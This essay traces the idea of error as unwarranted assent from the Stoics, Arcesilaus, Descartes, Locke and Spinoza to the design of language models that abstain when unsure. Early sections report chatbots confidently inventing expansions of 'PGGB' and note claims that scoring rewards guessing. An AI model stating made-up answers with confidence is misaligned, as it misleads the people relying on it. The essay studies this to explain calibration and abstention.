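# Error as unwarranted assent, and the design of AI systems that withhold commitment

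## Error, evidence and the choice not to answer

Suspension of judgment is a neutral stance towards a question that someone has considered. The Stoics and Descartes held different versions of the view that people go wrong when they accept claims their evidence does not support, and that the remedy is to suspend judgment until it does. This view now matters to people who build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these programs readily produce answers without any grounds.

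On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and each gave a made-up answer (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, with its DeepThink reasoning mode on, began "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

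PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for people who work in film and television. It can also stand for the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed in *Building pangenome graphs* for representing the variation among many genomes at once. Either expansion would have been a fair answer, and so would a request for context or "I don't know". ChatGPT began by correctly saying that the letters can stand for different things, but then gave a meaning that does not exist.

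### Producing, weighing and committing

Answering a question involves three steps that are easy to confuse. The first, which is harmless, is to produce a candidate, an answer that a mind or system has come up with but not yet accepted. A British reader who puzzles over PGGB might reasonably think of "Professional Golfers of Great Britain", but thinking of the name is no reason to believe that such a body exists.

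The next step is to weigh the candidate against the evidence. The simplest check is whether its words match the initials. Claude's expansion fails because none of its words begins with B. The other two pass, as do the golfers, but this is weak evidence because countless phrases would pass too. Better evidence would be a memory of seeing the phrase and the initials together, or a page on which some organisation uses both.

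The last step is to accept the candidate. In a person this is assent, which means accepting as true a claim one has considered. For a machine, "commitment" is a more cautious word, because we can see that a chatbot has given an answer without settling whether it believes anything. A system commits to a candidate when it gives that candidate as its answer or acts on it as true. Even people can give an answer without assenting to it. In an example of Colin Radford's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), Albert takes a quiz on English history and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is only guessing, and Radford concludes that he does not believe his own answer, though others reply that he believes it tacitly. With the three chatbots, we can see only the commitment, and cannot tell from their replies whether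 any weighing came before it.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models that decline to answer, describes an ideal process with separate steps. The system judges whether the question has an answer, generates a response, estimates its confidence in that response, and only then returns it or declines. Declining, or abstention, means producing an output that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". Abstention can also be partial, as when a system says that it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be. The survey also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, but a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may have excellent evidence about the method. The account of error concerns abstention for lack of evidence.

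### Assenting, rejecting and suspending

In *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a chapter in an open textbook, Barnett distinguishes three stances a person can take on a claim. Someone can assent to the claim that Marie Curie led the Underground Railroad, reject it as false, or suspend judgment on it. A person who has never thought about the matter has taken no stance.

Rejecting a claim means accepting that it is false, so rejection is a kind of assent and needs as much evidence as acceptance does. A reader who has never seen the initials PGGB has no more reason to deny that they stand for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" than to affirm it. Suspending judgment differs from both. It also differs from merely having no opinion, because the person who suspends judgment has considered the question. A switched-off computer gives no false answers, but it has not suspended judgment, because it has not considered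 any question.

Philosophers use "belief" for attitudes of very different strength. Barnett counts even a slight leaning as belief, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "outright belief" for something closer to a commitment or to being sure. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who thought Hillary Clinton was the favourite in the 2016 American presidential election, but that she might well lose, believed only in the weak sense that she would win. Assent is belief in the strong sense. The difference matters for the account of error because evidence also comes in degrees. If 51% of the marbles in an urn are blue, that is some reason to expect a blue one, but not enough to be sure of it.

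### Truth and warrant

A claim has warrant when the available evidence supports it well enough to make assent or commitment proper. (The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the word for something stronger, whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.) Claims can be true or false, with or without warrant, which gives four cases.

The ordinary good case is a true claim with warrant. Someone switches on a computer, sees it start, and concludes that it works. At the other extreme is a false belief without warrant, as when a fan believes that the home team will win because the thought is pleasant, and the team loses.

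The mixed cases are more instructive. William flips a coin and confidently believes, on no basis, that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but it was a lucky guess, and he would have held it just as firmly if the coin had been about to land heads. In the opposite case, a belief is false but well supported. Barnett's example comes from his time at school. Trustworthy teachers and textbooks taught him Newtonian physics, and he had no reason to suspect that they were simplifying. Relativity and quantum mechanics show that what he believed is not strictly true, but he was right to believe it on the evidence he had.

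These cases challenge the idea that error is assent without warrant, since William assented without warrant and got the right answer, while the schoolboy ended up with a false belief despite doing nothing wrong. Anyone who wants to keep the account has to say whether "error" means a false belief or a faulty way of forming beliefs, because withholding assent directly addresses only the second.

A belief can be both true and warranted without being knowledge. In one of Barnett's examples, a driver sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that one is there. The driver is looking at a rock, but there is a real sheep out of sight in a far corner. The belief is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would deny that the driver knows it. Even a very careful driver would not have discovered the rock without getting out of the car, which is a reason not to demand knowledge before every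 commitment when judging an answering system.

### How a language model comes to output an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program chooses one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. If it adds "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

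Language models produce answers to questions in the same way. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the token "Charles" should be very probable, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" should be very probable as the next token. In its simplest form, this procedure has no separate step for committing to a candidate answer, because the tokens that make up the candidate are already the answer.

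A language model also has no built-in way to return nothing, because the probabilities at each step add up to one, so it always produces something. Suppose, for illustration, that after the PGGB question a model gives a total probability of 2% to replies that amount to "I don't know" and spreads the other 98% evenly over a thousand different expansions. Each expansion then has a probability of only about 0.1%, but a random draw will still produce one of them 98 times in 100. That expansion will read as fluently as "Charles Darwin" did, because once its first invented word is in the text, the later words only have to fit it.

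A model therefore abstains only if abstention is among its likely outputs, which depends on its training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that basic training always requires a guess at the next word, so the hard part is getting models not to make things up. Developers train models further to stop them inventing answers, with imperfect success. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring models undermine this training by rewarding guesses. Invented answers are still avoidable because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would never invent an answer, though it would also be useless.

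The best systems have improved a good deal since the PGGB test. On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' factual recall test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part. Even the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of all the questions correctly, which left about a third on which it had to either abstain or get the answer wrong.

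### Confidence and calibration

To make that choice well, a system needs an estimate of the chance that its candidate answer is correct. This estimate is called confidence, and it can be read from the system's outputs or its internal states. Token probabilities measure something different. The 0.44 for "all" reflects how well the word continues the phrase, and "So long and thanks for all" is neither true nor false. Even when an answer can be true or false, its probability and the confidence in it can still differ. A correct answer that allows ten different wordings has its probability split among them, while a popular misconception with one standard wording may get a high probability.

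A confident tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong and all stated confidently. Since at most one title could be right, the disagreement was evidence against the answers, but a reader who saw only one reply would have missed it.

A confidence estimate is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain this with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast and about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so one wet day after a 20% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is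 poorly calibrated.

Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In a related example, OpenAI notes that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in it, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence, which is harder.

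Calibration lets a designer control error by setting a threshold, a level of confidence above which the system commits to an answer and below which it withholds one. If the system is calibrated and the threshold is 80%, at most about one in five of its answers will be wrong. Withholding lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and the system will decline some questions it would have got right.

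### Three questions about withholding

The well-supported falsehood is the obvious counterexample to the account of error as unwarranted assent. A defender of the account might answer that the pupil's classroom evidence supported only a weaker claim, for instance that Newton's laws hold closely enough for everyday objects, and that the pupil erred by accepting more. This reply may save the account, but it requires schoolchildren to judge the limits of their evidence very carefully.

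A second question is whether a machine can be justified in withholding an answer, rather than merely printing "I don't know". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe that it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. Good reasons for her belief exist, but she does not hold it for those reasons. An abstention can be unjustified in the same way if it is triggered by the question's wording rather than by a lack of evidence. The answer also depends on what justification is. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields truths, and a program's record can be checked for that. Others tie justification to the evidence in a subject's own mental states, and on that view someone would first have to say what counts as having evidence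 in a program.

Evidence alone does not seem to settle when a person or a system should withhold an answer, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Silence also causes problems, such as when someone needs to know whether the elevator can carry a piano.

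## Why the Stoics, their critics and Descartes traced error to assent

Anyone who wants a mind or a machine to make fewer errors must first decide whether an error is any false belief or any unwarranted one, even if it happens to be true. The Stoics and Descartes were chiefly concerned with unwarranted belief, and they thought a person who avoided it would never believe anything false. The Stoics' ancient critics replied that such a person would have to believe nothing at all.

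### Impression and assent

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Chrysippus, its third head, did the most to turn its doctrines into a system. No complete work by either man survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, historians rely on later writers, most of them hostile to the Stoics. The main sources for the Stoic theory of knowledge are Cicero, the Roman statesman, and Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second century CE.

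The theory starts from the impression, a change in the mind that makes a person aware of something. Hensley's *Stoic Epistemology* gives the example of someone who stands in front of a tree and has the thought "this is an oak tree". She does not yet believe it. She may assent to the thought, which means affirming it, or she may hold back because she notices that the light is poor or that she has little practice in telling oaks from similar trees.

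Most assents are automatic, as when a person in a sunny field at noon accepts that it is day. The Stoics held people responsible even for these assents, because an adult can always step back from an impression. They did not hold people responsible for receiving impressions, so they naturally looked for fault in assent.

The Stoics held that some impressions guarantee their own truth. They called these kataleptic, from a Greek word for seizing something with the hand, and thought that ordinary people have them all day long. Full knowledge also requires a grasp of the truth so secure that no argument could dislodge it, and only the sage, the Stoics' ideal of a perfectly wise person, has it. The sage assents only to kataleptic impressions. No head of the school claimed to be a sage. The Stoics considered everyone but the sage ignorant, and they compared people who have made some progress to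 a man drowning an arm's length below the surface.

Anyone who assents to a non-kataleptic impression holds an opinion, and the sage has no opinions. The ancient reports disagree about whether an opinion can be true. Sextus defines opinion as "weak and false assent", where "weak" means that an argument could overturn it, while a later compiler, Stobaeus, counts every assent to a non-kataleptic impression as opinion. Hensley thinks the evidence is too thin to decide between them and withholds judgment.

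Sextus makes clear that an impression can be true without being kataleptic. He reports that some people in a frenzy have impressions that are true only by chance. Shogry's *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth* gives the example of a man who keeps hallucinating pink elephants, and one day a circus parades a pink elephant in front of him. His impression is true this time, but he would have had it even if the street were empty. The sage would not assent to such an impression, even though it is true.

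Zeno's definition of the kataleptic impression has three clauses:

1. It comes from what is the case.
2. It is moulded in exact agreement with what is the case.
3. It is of a kind that could not come from what is not the case.

Scholars disagree about almost every word of this definition. On Shogry's reading, the first clause excludes false impressions, such as the impression of an elephant produced by a lifelike mechanical one. The second excludes impressions that match the facts by accident. Suppose a graduate student who thinks it is Saturday reads the Saturday timetable and plans to catch the 12:15. It is Friday, when the train is due at 11:45, but it is running half an hour late. His belief that he will catch a train if he reaches the station by 12:10 is true only because the delay happens to make up for his mistake about the day. The third clause, which the critics attacked, adds that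 no false impression could be just like a kataleptic one.

Under the Stoic rule, withholding assent can also be an error. Sextus tells of Menelaus, who had a kataleptic impression of his wife Helen standing before him but refused to believe it because he was convinced he had left her on his ship. Shogry counts both this refusal and opinion as ways of going wrong in assent.

### Arcesilaus's argument

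Arcesilaus led Plato's Academy for more than 25 years, until his death in 241/40 BCE. Like Socrates, he wrote nothing and argued from premises that his opponents already accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) sets out his case against Zeno as two linked arguments, which fit together like this:

1. It is irrational to assent to an impression that is not kataleptic, since that is to hold an opinion.
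2. An impression is kataleptic only if it is true and no false impression could be indistinguishable from it.
3. Any true impression could be matched by a false one that is indistinguishable from it.
4. So no impression is kataleptic (from 2 and 3).
5. So it is irrational to assent to any impression (from 1 and 4).

The first two premises are Stoic doctrine, and the conclusion follows from the three together, so a Stoic has to reject the third. Arcesilaus seems to have defended that premise in two ways. First, he pointed to objects that nobody can tell apart, such as twins, eggs, grains of sand, or wax impressions from the same seal. If a trickster swaps the egg someone is looking at for another, she will think she is still looking at the first, and her impression will seem exactly as good as before. Second, he appealed to dreams, illusions and madness, in which false impressions can be as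 convincing as true ones.

Ancient sources differ on whether Arcesilaus believed his own conclusion. Sextus presents the argument only as a move against the Stoics, while Cicero reports that Arcesilaus agreed with it. If he believed the conclusion because of the premises, he was giving the kind of assent that the conclusion rules out. Some scholars therefore suggest that he adopted it only as a working hypothesis. Others think that he was unable to assent because the arguments on both sides were equally strong, or that he was left believing the conclusion without claiming to justify it.

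Non-Stoics can escape the argument more easily. In *Academica* (H. Rackham's 1933 translation), Cicero says he would have little quarrel with a follower of Aristotle, who would drop Zeno's third clause and let the wise man sometimes hold an opinion. He adds that hardly anyone before Zeno had insisted on either the clause or the ban on opinion. Cicero thinks Zeno was right on both points, but admits that he will no doubt go on holding opinions.

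Anyone who finds universal suspension absurd can therefore avoid it in two ways. One is to lower the standard of warrant, so that a warranted impression could have been false. The other is to permit some assent without warrant, which W. K. Clifford and William James debated in the nineteenth century. The later Academics also disagreed about whether to permit it. Carneades, who answered the charge that people who never assent cannot act, sometimes maintained that even the wise person holds opinions. Some Academics agreed with him, while others denied that this was his own view. His pupil Clitomachus praised him for the almost Herculean labour of ridding the mind of "that fierce wild beast, the act of assent".

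### The trained expert

The Stoics rejected the third premise. They believed that no two things are exactly alike, so there is always some difference for a trained eye to find. Lucullus, the character in Cicero's dialogue who argues against the sceptics, says that the poultry keepers of Delos could usually tell by looking at an egg which hen had laid it.

Shogry explains the effect of the training through the Stoic view that the mind builds an impression out of the concepts it has. This is why a musician can hear a four-note motif where an amateur hears only violins. In the same way, the Delian farmer has an impression of one egg that the other egg could not have given him. Since only the farmer can distinguish the two impressions, everyone else should withhold assent.

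This requires people to know where their expertise stops. In another of the sceptics' examples, a snake puts its head out of a hole and withdraws it, and then a head appears again. A sage who has never studied snakes cannot tell whether it is the same snake and suspends judgment, but can still safely accept that at least one animal is coming out of a hole. Sextus lists five things that have to be in order before a kataleptic impression can arise: the sense organ, the object, the place, the manner in which the object affects the senses, and the mind. The sage checks all five and, according to Cicero, also withholds assent when there is no time to look properly.

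Hallucinations are a harder case, because practice with eggs or snakes doesn't help someone who is hallucinating. Shogry accepts that a hallucination can be as sharp and detailed as ordinary sight. In the Stoics' own example, Orestes in his madness mistook his sister Electra for a Fury, and apparently nothing in the impression looked wrong. Shogry suggests that the sage would rely on memory. A spell of madness begins and ends with odd experiences, such as a room that seems to spin, and a sage who remembers the spinning will distrust whatever follows until the spell is over.

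Cicero found this incredible. Even Hercules, whom some Stoics counted among the wise, killed his own children in a fit of madness, believing them to be an enemy's. Shogry replies that people can get better at such recollection with practice, but acknowledges that this assumes that breakdowns are always noticeable and that they soon pass. The first assumption is hard to accept, because a mind could go wrong too gradually to notice, and the memory that nothing odd has happened is itself an impression, which a disordered mind might supply. The Stoic advice would prevent many mistakes, but it does not seem able to prevent all of them, as the sage's perfect record requires.

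### What marks a good impression

Scholars disagree about what makes an impression kataleptic. Externalists, following the historian Michael Frede, say it is how the impression came about, which the person having it may be unable to observe. Internalists say it is a clarity that the person can notice. Nawar (2014), in *The Stoic Account of Apprehension*, combines the two views by requiring both the right cause and clarity.

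Nawar argues for the internalist element with the example of a clerk who is told to accept only genuine banknotes. A note is genuine because of where it was printed, but the clerk cannot see that and needs a rule about something visible, such as the watermark. Likewise, people cannot directly follow the instruction to assent only to impressions with the right cause, but they can follow "assent only to what is clear". Nawar also points out that the sceptics kept asking how anyone could tell good impressions from bad ones, a question that would have missed the point if only the cause mattered.

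Frede worried that internalism leads to a regress. If I must first judge that my impression is clear, then I need a clear impression of its clarity, and so on without end. Nawar answers that the impression only has to be clear, and that I do not also have to judge that it is clear.

Shogry agrees that every kataleptic impression is clear but, unlike Nawar, thinks that other impressions can be equally clear. In the banknote analogy, Shogry allows for perfect forgeries, so a careful clerk would also consider who is paying and whether the light is good. Nawar admits that the main difficulty for the Stoics is explaining why an impression with the wrong cause could never be clear. Vivid dreams suggest that it could. If so, a person deciding whether to assent has to consider the circumstances as well as the impression.

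### Descartes on the intellect and the will

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, trans. Jonathan Bennett, 2004), Descartes came to the problem of error through theology. He had argued that a perfect God created him and would not deceive him, so he had to explain why he made mistakes. He could not explain them just by saying that he was finite and lacked some knowledge, because he took error to be the lack of something he ought to have.

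His answer, in the Fourth Meditation, is that error needs two faculties. The intellect presents ideas but affirms and denies nothing, so it cannot be mistaken. Whether he imagines a goat or a chimera, it is equally true that he imagines it. The will accepts or rejects what the intellect presents. His intellect is limited and understands only some things, but his will can say yes or no to anything at all. He falls into error when he lets the will range over matters that the intellect does not understand. Nothing is wrong with either faculty, and the fault lies in his use of the will. (Spinoza soon rejected the whole division, holding that to have an idea is already to affirm it.)

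When Descartes asked whether anything existed, he saw that his asking proved that he existed, and he could not help judging that he did. He says that a great light in his intellect produced a great inclination in his will. But when he asks whether his thinking nature is the same as his bodily nature, he finds no convincing reason for either answer and is drawn to neither. Even when one answer seems probable, the thought that it is only a conjecture is enough to push him toward the other.

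Descartes concludes that he should withhold judgment on whatever he does not perceive clearly and distinctly. In his later *Principles of Philosophy*, he calls a perception clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from all others that every part of it is clear. A bad pain is clear but often not distinct, because people confuse it with an obscure judgment about something in the painful spot.

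Someone who breaks the rule is in error if he picks the wrong answer, but Descartes says he is still at fault if he picks the right one, because he reached the truth "by sheer chance". The Stoics judged the man with the pink elephant the same way, and the verdict also applies to a gambler who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. Descartes admits that the rule is hard to keep in mind. He says God could have made him always remember it, but instead he has to make it a habit through repeated meditation.

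Descartes' standard is stricter than that of the Stoics, who trusted healthy senses in ordinary conditions. He points out that the senses make the sun look very small, although astronomy shows it to be many times larger than the earth. The Stoics also assumed that a deranged mind recovers, but Descartes considered whether a god might have made him go wrong even when adding two and three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, he preferred a standard that excludes some truths to one that justifies some falsehoods. He did recognise lesser grades of knowledge. He held that an atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but lacks the highest kind of knowledge because an atheist cannot rule out being deceived.

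### Locke on degrees of assent

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), was more willing to rely on probability because he thought people have nothing better to go on for most purposes. He therefore held that assent should come in degrees, from full assurance down to conjecture and doubt, in proportion to a claim's probability. That probability depends on how well the claim fits a person's own experience and on the testimony of others, including the number of witnesses and how honest and skilled they seem. Locke's "assent" thus covers both the outright acceptance the Stoics meant and something closer to what people now call confidence.

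Locke defines error as a mistake of judgment, in which someone assents to what is not true. He says people err because they lack evidence, lack the ability to use it, are unwilling to use it, or measure probability wrongly, for instance by trusting a favourite authority or believing what suits their passions. He agrees with Descartes about luck, and doubts that happening to be right excuses believing without reason.

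### False beliefs without fault

Locke also tells a story that poses a problem for the whole approach. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that in cold weather the water in Holland sometimes grew so hard that men could walk on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but was now sure the ambassador was lying. Everything in the king's experience counted against the claim. The king seems to have judged much as Locke recommends, and he was wrong. His case resembles that of the pupil who learned Newtonian physics from trustworthy teachers.

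A strict Stoic or Cartesian can deny that the king had warrant. On their view, his evidence left room for falsehood, so he should have suspended judgment. This reply preserves the theory that all false belief is unwarranted assent, but its standard is so strict that the king also had no right to believe that the river outside his palace would still be liquid in the morning.

A milder reply, as with the pupil, is that the king accepted too broad a claim. He could have accepted only that water does not harden in Siam, just as the sage looking at the snakes accepted only that there was an animal. But the sage knew he was no expert on snakes, and the king had no such warning about ice. The ambassador's good record may have been a warning, in which case the king was too confident when he said he was "sure".

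Suppose he had been only 95% confident, and that his evidence supported exactly that. If he accepted many claims on evidence of that strength, about one in twenty would be false, and he would be blameless in every case. He could avoid some of these mistakes by demanding stronger evidence, but avoiding all of them would require certainty.

The account therefore cannot count every false belief as unwarranted without also counting most of what sensible people believe as unwarranted. Only a standard of warrant that guarantees truth would exclude every false belief, and most sensible beliefs don't meet that standard. Under a weaker standard that sensible people often meet, some warranted beliefs are false.

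Descartes may have cared less about falsehood than he seems to. In reply to critics, he asked why it should bother us if something we are unshakably convinced of appeared false to God or an angel, and so was false "absolutely speaking". On one reading, discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concedes that perfect certainty is compatible with error and wants a conviction that nothing could give him reason to doubt. Others have thought that by truth he meant the coherence of our beliefs, and interpreters still disagree.

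### Faults that come before assent

The opposite difficulty is that people can do wrong before they assent to anything. A voter who likes the mayor, for example, might read only the newspaper that the mayor's brother owns, find no report of corruption, and conclude that the mayor is honest. Her conclusion fits what she has read, but she had already done wrong by reading so little.

Part of the answer is that her evidence is weaker than it looks. If she knows who owns the paper, she can infer very little from its silence about the mayor, so she has assented to too much after all. The Stoics have a further reply, because they held that every human action follows from assent to the thought that the action is appropriate. When the voter put down the paper and looked no further, she must have accepted, without good grounds, that she had read enough.

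This is ingenious, and it works for people who decide to stop looking, but not for those who never think to look. An inspector who forgets that a bridge has a second set of supports has had no impression of them, and so has nothing to withhold assent from. Locke's account suits such cases better. He thought that people can hardly help believing the more probable side once they see the evidence, but that they can often choose whether to keep inquiring, so he put much of the blame on their failure to inquire.

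Impressions can also be corrupt. Shogry, in *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism*, imagines a lover of wine and a lover of money who are both offered a glass of Merlot at breakfast. Shogry argues that on the Stoic view the money-lover doesn't reject the thought that it would be fitting to drink the wine, but never has it. The wine-lover does have the thought, and assents to it, because a false opinion about the value of wine has already shaped how the glass appears.

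Shogry compares this with a modern experiment, the Shooter Task. Players of a simple video game see images of men, some armed and some not, and must decide whether to shoot. They shoot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. Some theorists suggest that racist beliefs make the black men look more threatening. The number of shots alone cannot confirm this, since black and white men might look equally threatening to players who are still readier to shoot the black men. But if the theorists are right, a player could accept only what he seemed to see clearly and still act on a prejudice.

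The Stoics would answer that the prejudice is an opinion, and that the player acquired it by assenting to something without warrant. His impression is distorted now because he assented badly before. This is plausible for an adult who picked up a prejudice through carelessness, but less so for someone who grew up with it. According to one ancient report, the Stoics thought that children acquire reason only at seven. Assent requires reason, so a child who absorbs a prejudice at five does so without assenting to anything.

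The theory survives these objections if it is limited to blame. A person is at fault for assenting more firmly than the available evidence warrants, whether or not the claim is true. By this standard, the gambler is at fault and the king of Siam is not, at least if he was no surer than he should have been. The theory still does not explain every false belief, and it leaves out some faults. The inspector needs a better checklist, and the prejudiced player needs to unlearn the prejudice, which more caution when judging may not achieve.

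By this standard, an answering system would not be at fault for a false answer taken from a normally reliable reference work if it had no sign that the entry was wrong. It would be at fault for guessing, even if the guess was correct. Whether it had looked in the right places would be a separate question.

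## Whether a mind can consider a claim without believing it

Anyone who advises people to withhold assent assumes that they can consider a claim before accepting it. Descartes relied on these being separate steps to explain error. Baruch Spinoza, who had written a textbook on Descartes' philosophy, denied that they are separate. If Spinoza was right, people cannot follow the advice in the way Descartes intended, and designers have less reason to expect that a machine can take in a claim without relying on it.

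### Spinoza's winged horse

Spinoza argues in Part 2, Proposition 49 of the *Ethics*, published posthumously in 1677, that the mind's only affirmations and denials are those its ideas involve simply by being ideas. His proof uses a triangle. A person cannot affirm that its angles add up to two right angles without having the idea of a triangle. Spinoza adds that a person cannot have the idea without the affirmation either, because having angles with that sum is part of what a triangle is. He concludes that a separate will would add nothing, and that will and intellect are the same thing.

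The triangle is a convenient example because the property follows from its nature. Claims that could be false are harder cases. In the scholium, a note that follows the proposition, Spinoza considers the objection that someone can imagine a winged horse without granting that one exists. This person seems to perceive something and withhold assent.

Spinoza replies with the example of a child who imagines a winged horse and has nothing else in mind. Because the child has no idea that excludes the horse's existence, the child regards it as present. Spinoza says that to perceive a winged horse is just to affirm wings of a horse. An adult can imagine the horse without believing it exists, but only because the adult also has ideas that exclude its existence, or perceives that the idea of it is inadequate (roughly, too partial or confused to settle the matter).

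On this account, someone who suspends judgment sees that she does not perceive the thing adequately; she does not decide to suspend it. In support, Spinoza argues that nobody can choose to doubt what is happening in a dream while dreaming, yet people do doubt it when they dream that they are dreaming.

Descartes and Spinoza would therefore give different help to a gullible reader who has just read that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Descartes would tell her to refuse assent until she has better evidence. Spinoza would say that this instruction works only if it gives her another thought, such as that chatbots make up acronyms.

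People seem to grasp many thoughts without affirming them, which is an obvious difficulty for Spinoza. "Is the door locked?" and "The door is locked" have the same content, but only the second is an assertion. Anthony Kenny took this kind of distinction from the logician Gottlob Frege and used it to make sense of Descartes' theory. A follower of Spinoza could reply that someone who asks the question is also thinking of an unlocked door, and that each thought stops the other from becoming a belief. The same reply would cover someone who supposes something for the sake of argument, since she knows she is only supposing it.

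If any further thought can block belief, Spinoza and Descartes will agree about nearly every adult, because adults nearly always have other thoughts. They disagree about the hard-to-find case of a child who has only one idea.

### How far anyone thought assent was free

Descartes thought that people cannot choose whether to assent to a clear and distinct perception while they attend to it. His perception of his own existence, for example, compelled his assent. In a letter of 1645 he allowed one exception. He wrote that we can withhold assent even from a clearly perceived truth if we think it good to prove our freedom by doing so, though in practice we hardly can.

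In *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), an answer to his former supporter Henricus Regius, Descartes explained why he had assigned judgment to the will. Jayasekera, in *Responsibility in Descartes's Theory of Judgment*, finds two reasons in the passage. The first is that perception only provides something to judge, so the mind still has to affirm or deny it. The second is that people are often free to withhold assent from what they perceive. This freedom is consistent with Descartes's view that clear perception compels assent, because people perceive many things obscurely.

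On the usual interpretation, Descartes assigned judgment to the will so that God would not be to blame for our errors. Jayasekera objects that Descartes could have done this by making judgment a voluntary act of the intellect, as his predecessors had, and thinks Descartes had a broader concern with responsibility. Descartes held that people deserve praise or blame only for what depends on them. He thought the mind receives ideas as wax receives shapes, so he counted only its volitions as its own actions. Spinoza also rejected this picture of the mind, and complained about people who treat ideas as mute paintings on a panel.

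The Stoics also thought that kataleptic impressions, the kind that guarantee their own truth, leave little room for choice. According to Sextus, such an impression "all but grabs us by the hair and draws us into assent". Michael Frede thought this power to cause assent distinguishes kataleptic impressions from others, and many scholars now hold that assent always follows them. Nawar disagrees, citing exceptions that Sextus himself gives. Menelaus believed that Helen was on his ship, so he did not accept that he was seeing her elsewhere. Admetus believed that the dead do not return, so he did not accept that Hercules had brought back his wife Alcestis. The impressions may still have drawn both men toward assent, and the cases fit Spinoza's view fairly well, because each man held another belief that prevented him from assenting.

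Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that nobody can believe something at will. If someone offered me a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, I could say so, but I could not believe it. Williams argued that this is not just a human limitation, like being unable to blush at will, because to believe something is to take it to be true. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know this. I could not then regard it as a view of how things are, so it would not be a belief.

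Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams by imagining people who can adopt a belief at will but immediately forget that they did so, and therefore have no reason to distrust it. His example suggests that Williams has shown only that people cannot knowingly keep a belief they chose in this way.

Either way, the argument counts less against withholding than against believing, because withholding does not require taking anything to be true. People also have a good deal of indirect control over what they believe. A juror who cannot simply stop believing that the defendant is guilty can still reread the defence's evidence or ask for another day. Even Spinoza could recommend this, since looking again supplies new ideas, though he would deny that the juror freely chose to look.

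But indirect control takes time. If understanding a claim means accepting it at first, then people who are too busy to check will be left with beliefs they had no chance to assess. Psychologists have studied whether this happens.

### Gilbert's interrupted readers

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the mind to a library. In Descartes' library, the librarian reads each new book, then tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag. This saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads it. The two librarians give the same answers if they have time to finish. If something interrupts them, Descartes' librarian will say she does not know what the new book is, while Spinoza's will call it non-fiction.

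The psychologists told 35 students at the University of Texas that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense. After most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. To interrupt the students' thinking, a tone sometimes sounded three-quarters of a second later, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they had to say whether each statement was true, was false, had appeared without any information about its truth, or was new to them.

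| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly called true | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly called false | 55% | 35% |
| True statements called false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements called true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption did not harm the students' memory of true statements, but it cut correct answers about false ones by 20 percentage points. Students called false statements true 12 points more often, as we would expect if the mind worked like Spinoza's library. The other 8 points came from students answering that a false statement had come without information or was new. Gilbert and colleagues also checked whether the students had forgotten the interrupted statements and tended to guess "true". When the students saw new statements, they called 8% of them false and 3% true, so they had no general tendency to guess "true".

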